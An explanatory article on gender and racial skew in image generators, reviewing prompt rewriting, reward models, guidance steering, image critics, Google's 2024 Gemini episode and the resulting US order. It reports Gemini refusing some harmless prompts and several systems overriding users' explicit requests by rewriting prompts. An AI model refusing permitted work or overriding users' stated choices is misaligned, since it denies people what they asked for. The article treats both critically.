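The fixed fairness instruction made the skew slightly worse in both generators. Rewriting the user's prompt hardly helped. But the published example changes "A doctor" to "A healthcare professional in diverse settings", which doesn't specify gender or race, so the result is weak evidence against adding words that do.

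FairPro, the researchers' own method, did best. The language model identifies the stereotypes a prompt is likely to trigger, then writes a new system prompt to counter them while keeping any traits the user specified. This increases the computation needed by about 5% for Qwen-Image and 23% for SANA1.5. But the images were still heavily skewed. Across the full set of prompts, Qwen-Image's gender score fell from 0.925 to 0.816 and its age score only from 0.978 to 0.958.

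### A reward model that judges prompts

Zwakenberg, Tacoma and colleagues (2025) built DJ-PO (Diverse Job Prompt Optimizer), a system that uses a reward model, the usual source of the problem, to help correct it. The reward model scores a prompt by how likely it is to produce a stereotyped picture of a job. If the score is below 0.12, a language model rewrites the prompt.

According to Hugging Face's *DJ-PO Reward Model* page, ten people ranked images made from stereotypical, neutral and diverse prompts for 40 jobs, which gave 1,200 ranked pairs of prompt and image. GPT-4o then paraphrased each prompt eight times, and each paraphrase was given the original's ranking, for a total of 10,800 examples. The reward model is small. A ready-made text encoder turns the prompt into 768 numbers, and one trained layer turns those into a score. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.49 with people's rankings,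 where 1 would be perfect agreement.

In a separate test, 20 people made 200 rankings of images from original and optimised prompts, with higher ranks meaning less stereotypical. The average rank was 2.55 for the originals and 4.45 for the optimised ones. These averages are consistent with sets of six images, three of each kind, where perfect separation would give 2 and 5. The effect is large, but the page has no count of who appeared, so the optimised CEOs could be an even mix of men and women or nearly all women.

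Eight of the ten labellers were Dutch, one was Polish and one was Turkish, and their average age was 23.7. This tool for correcting stereotypes relies on far fewer people than HPDv2, which used 57 contractors, and its developers acknowledge its Western perspective. The reward model also takes only text as input, so it can't detect when the generated images don't reflect the new words.

### Steering during generation

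Fair Diffusion, a 2023 method by Friedrich and colleagues, leaves the prompt as it is and changes the network's predictions instead. At each step, it adds another push on top of ordinary guidance. In simplified form, the combined prediction is

$$\epsilon_\varnothing + w\,(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_\varnothing) + s\,(\epsilon_{\text{female}} - \epsilon_{\text{male}})$$

where $\epsilon_\varnothing$, $\epsilon_p$, $\epsilon_{\text{female}}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{male}}$ are the network's predictions for an empty prompt, the user's prompt and the two gender descriptions, $w$ is the guidance scale and $s$ is the strength of the push. A random draw decides the direction of the push for each picture, so the operator can aim for 50% women, 31% or any other share.

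The original prompt still guides the picture, so the office and pose can stay much the same. But the operator has to decide in advance which traits to adjust, and needs access to the network's predictions, which customers of a commercial service don't have.

### Inspecting the pictures

Wan and Chang developed a critic model that checks the images DALL·E 3 generates of two people, after a simpler correction had failed. They had first added a sentence to the prompt saying that anyone could hold either job, regardless of gender. For the ten most stereotyped jobs, the share of people who matched the stereotype fell from 96% to 63%. For senior and junior people in the same field, it fell from 59% to 44%, so these pictures now leaned against the stereotype.

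Wan and Chang's alternative, FairCritic, has DALL·E 3 generate several images from the same prompt, then uses a version of GPT-4 that can process images to check them for bias. If GPT-4 finds a bias, it writes specific guidelines, which the software adds to the prompt before DALL·E 3 generates new images. Wan and Chang allowed only one such revision.

| People in the paired pictures | Before | After FairCritic |
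|---|---|---|
| Men in stereotypically male jobs | 75% | 49% |
| Women in stereotypically female jobs | 73% | 53% |
| Men in senior roles | 60% | 49% |
| Women in junior roles | 59% | 56% |

Wan and Chang call the result near-perfect fairness, which is accurate on average, but individual jobs may still be skewed. FairCritic probably avoided the overshoot because its critic evaluated a batch of pictures and could respond to a skew in either direction. This makes it slower, since someone who wants one picture of a CEO has to wait for several to be generated and inspected.

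*KG-FairDiff* (2026) rewrites a prompt in up to five rounds. Before each rewrite, it looks up the five most relevant entries in a hand-built collection of about 1,200 facts about stereotypes, counterexamples and cultures. GPT-4o both rewrites the prompt and validates the result, so it may miss the same problems in both steps.

*Ethical-Lens* (Cai, Yin et al., 2024) combines prompt rewriting with a classifier that checks the finished images and can edit the people in them. When GPT-4 judged the images, SDXL's gender imbalance on prompts about people fell from 0.84 to 0.20, racial imbalance from 0.86 to 0.41, and age imbalance from 0.94 to 0.57. Under a second evaluation method, gender imbalance fell less, from 0.63 to 0.26. The images matched their prompts slightly less well, and the system blocked about 4% of requests.

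### Google's Gemini in February 2024

A correction that ignores context can introduce new errors, as happened with Google's chatbot Gemini. Within three weeks of the launch of its image feature, users were sharing historically inaccurate images. MobileSyrup's *Google admits to its Gemini image generator struggles* (2024) lists racially diverse German soldiers from the Nazi era and Founding Fathers of the United States who weren't white. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people.

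Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation on 23 February in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning, he said, "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and the model became far more cautious than Google intended, refusing some harmless prompts. He called the resulting images "embarrassing and wrong".

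Raghavan didn't specify whether "tuning" meant retraining the model, hidden instructions or added words, so the episode isn't clear evidence specifically about prompt rewriting. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that the offence and bias were "completely unacceptable", according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2024). He promised new product guidelines, a better launch process and more testing. Google's generators were producing images of people again by 2025, when Raza and colleagues tested Imagen 4.0.

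The mistake was to treat every prompt that didn't mention race as if it left race open. A prompt for "a German soldier in 1943" mostly doesn't, unlike one for "a CEO". OpenAI later tested its own products on prompts such as "the founding fathers", and reported that the people shown had the expected traits 92% of the time with DALL·E 3 and 97% with 4o image generation. Those prompts are easy because everyone in the group shared the same traits. "A CEO in the 1960s" is harder because nearly all CEOs then were men, but a few were women.

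### Current products and the US order

OpenAI's stated policy in March 2025 was that when a prompt left out details about people, its model should show a relevant range of people, not always the most common kind. The company hoped eventually to adapt the results to each user's location, and it planned to add more diverse examples to later training. Users can override the defaults by specifying traits or changing their personalisation settings.

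Popular AI reports that one of OpenAI's interfaces for developers still revises image prompts automatically and returns the revised text. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a "thinking mode" that can search the web and reason about a basic prompt before drawing, but doesn't explain how that process chooses a person's gender or race. In Mind the Product's April 2026 test, neutral prompts still produced seven men and nine white people in 11 pictures, so any correction in use left an obvious default toward men and white people, at least in that small sample.

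The Gemini episode also influenced US policy. In July 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in images. The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow the principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 on writing these principles into contracts. The order applies to government purchasing, so it doesn't ban diversity corrections in products for the public. It also sets no target for who should appear as a CEO.

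### When the prompt leaves the person open

Critics object that hidden rewriting overrides users' requests. Popular AI collected several complaints. One user's storyboard character changed ethnicity from picture to picture. A developer who asked for a child named Kate making pizza with friends received a rewritten prompt that gave the children five different ethnicities. In 2025, an Adobe Firefly user reported unwanted demographic mixtures in historical illustrations despite explicit instructions. These are individual reports and don't show how often the problem occurs.

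Popular AI also cites an experiment, summarised by Microsoft Research, in which 1,891 people tried to reproduce a target image. Automatic revision of their prompts removed 58% of DALL·E 3's advantage over DALL·E 2. This shows that rewriting can get in the way of people who know what they want, though the experiment wasn't about diversity.

Leaving the prompt alone is also a problem, because the generator then uses a default that the user didn't choose either. The writer for Mind the Product noticed this while building a tool that made job adverts for small businesses. It kept showing window cleaners as young white men and office managers as young white women, so businesses using it would have published adverts showing an age, race and gender they hadn't chosen.

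Rewriting a prompt is hardest to defend when it contradicts something the user specified or the context implies, and easier to defend for a prompt like "a CEO", where the software has to choose what the person looks like. Showing users the revised prompt would address much of the complaint about secrecy, since they could delete any word they didn't want. The generator's own default is harder to notice because it shows only across many pictures.
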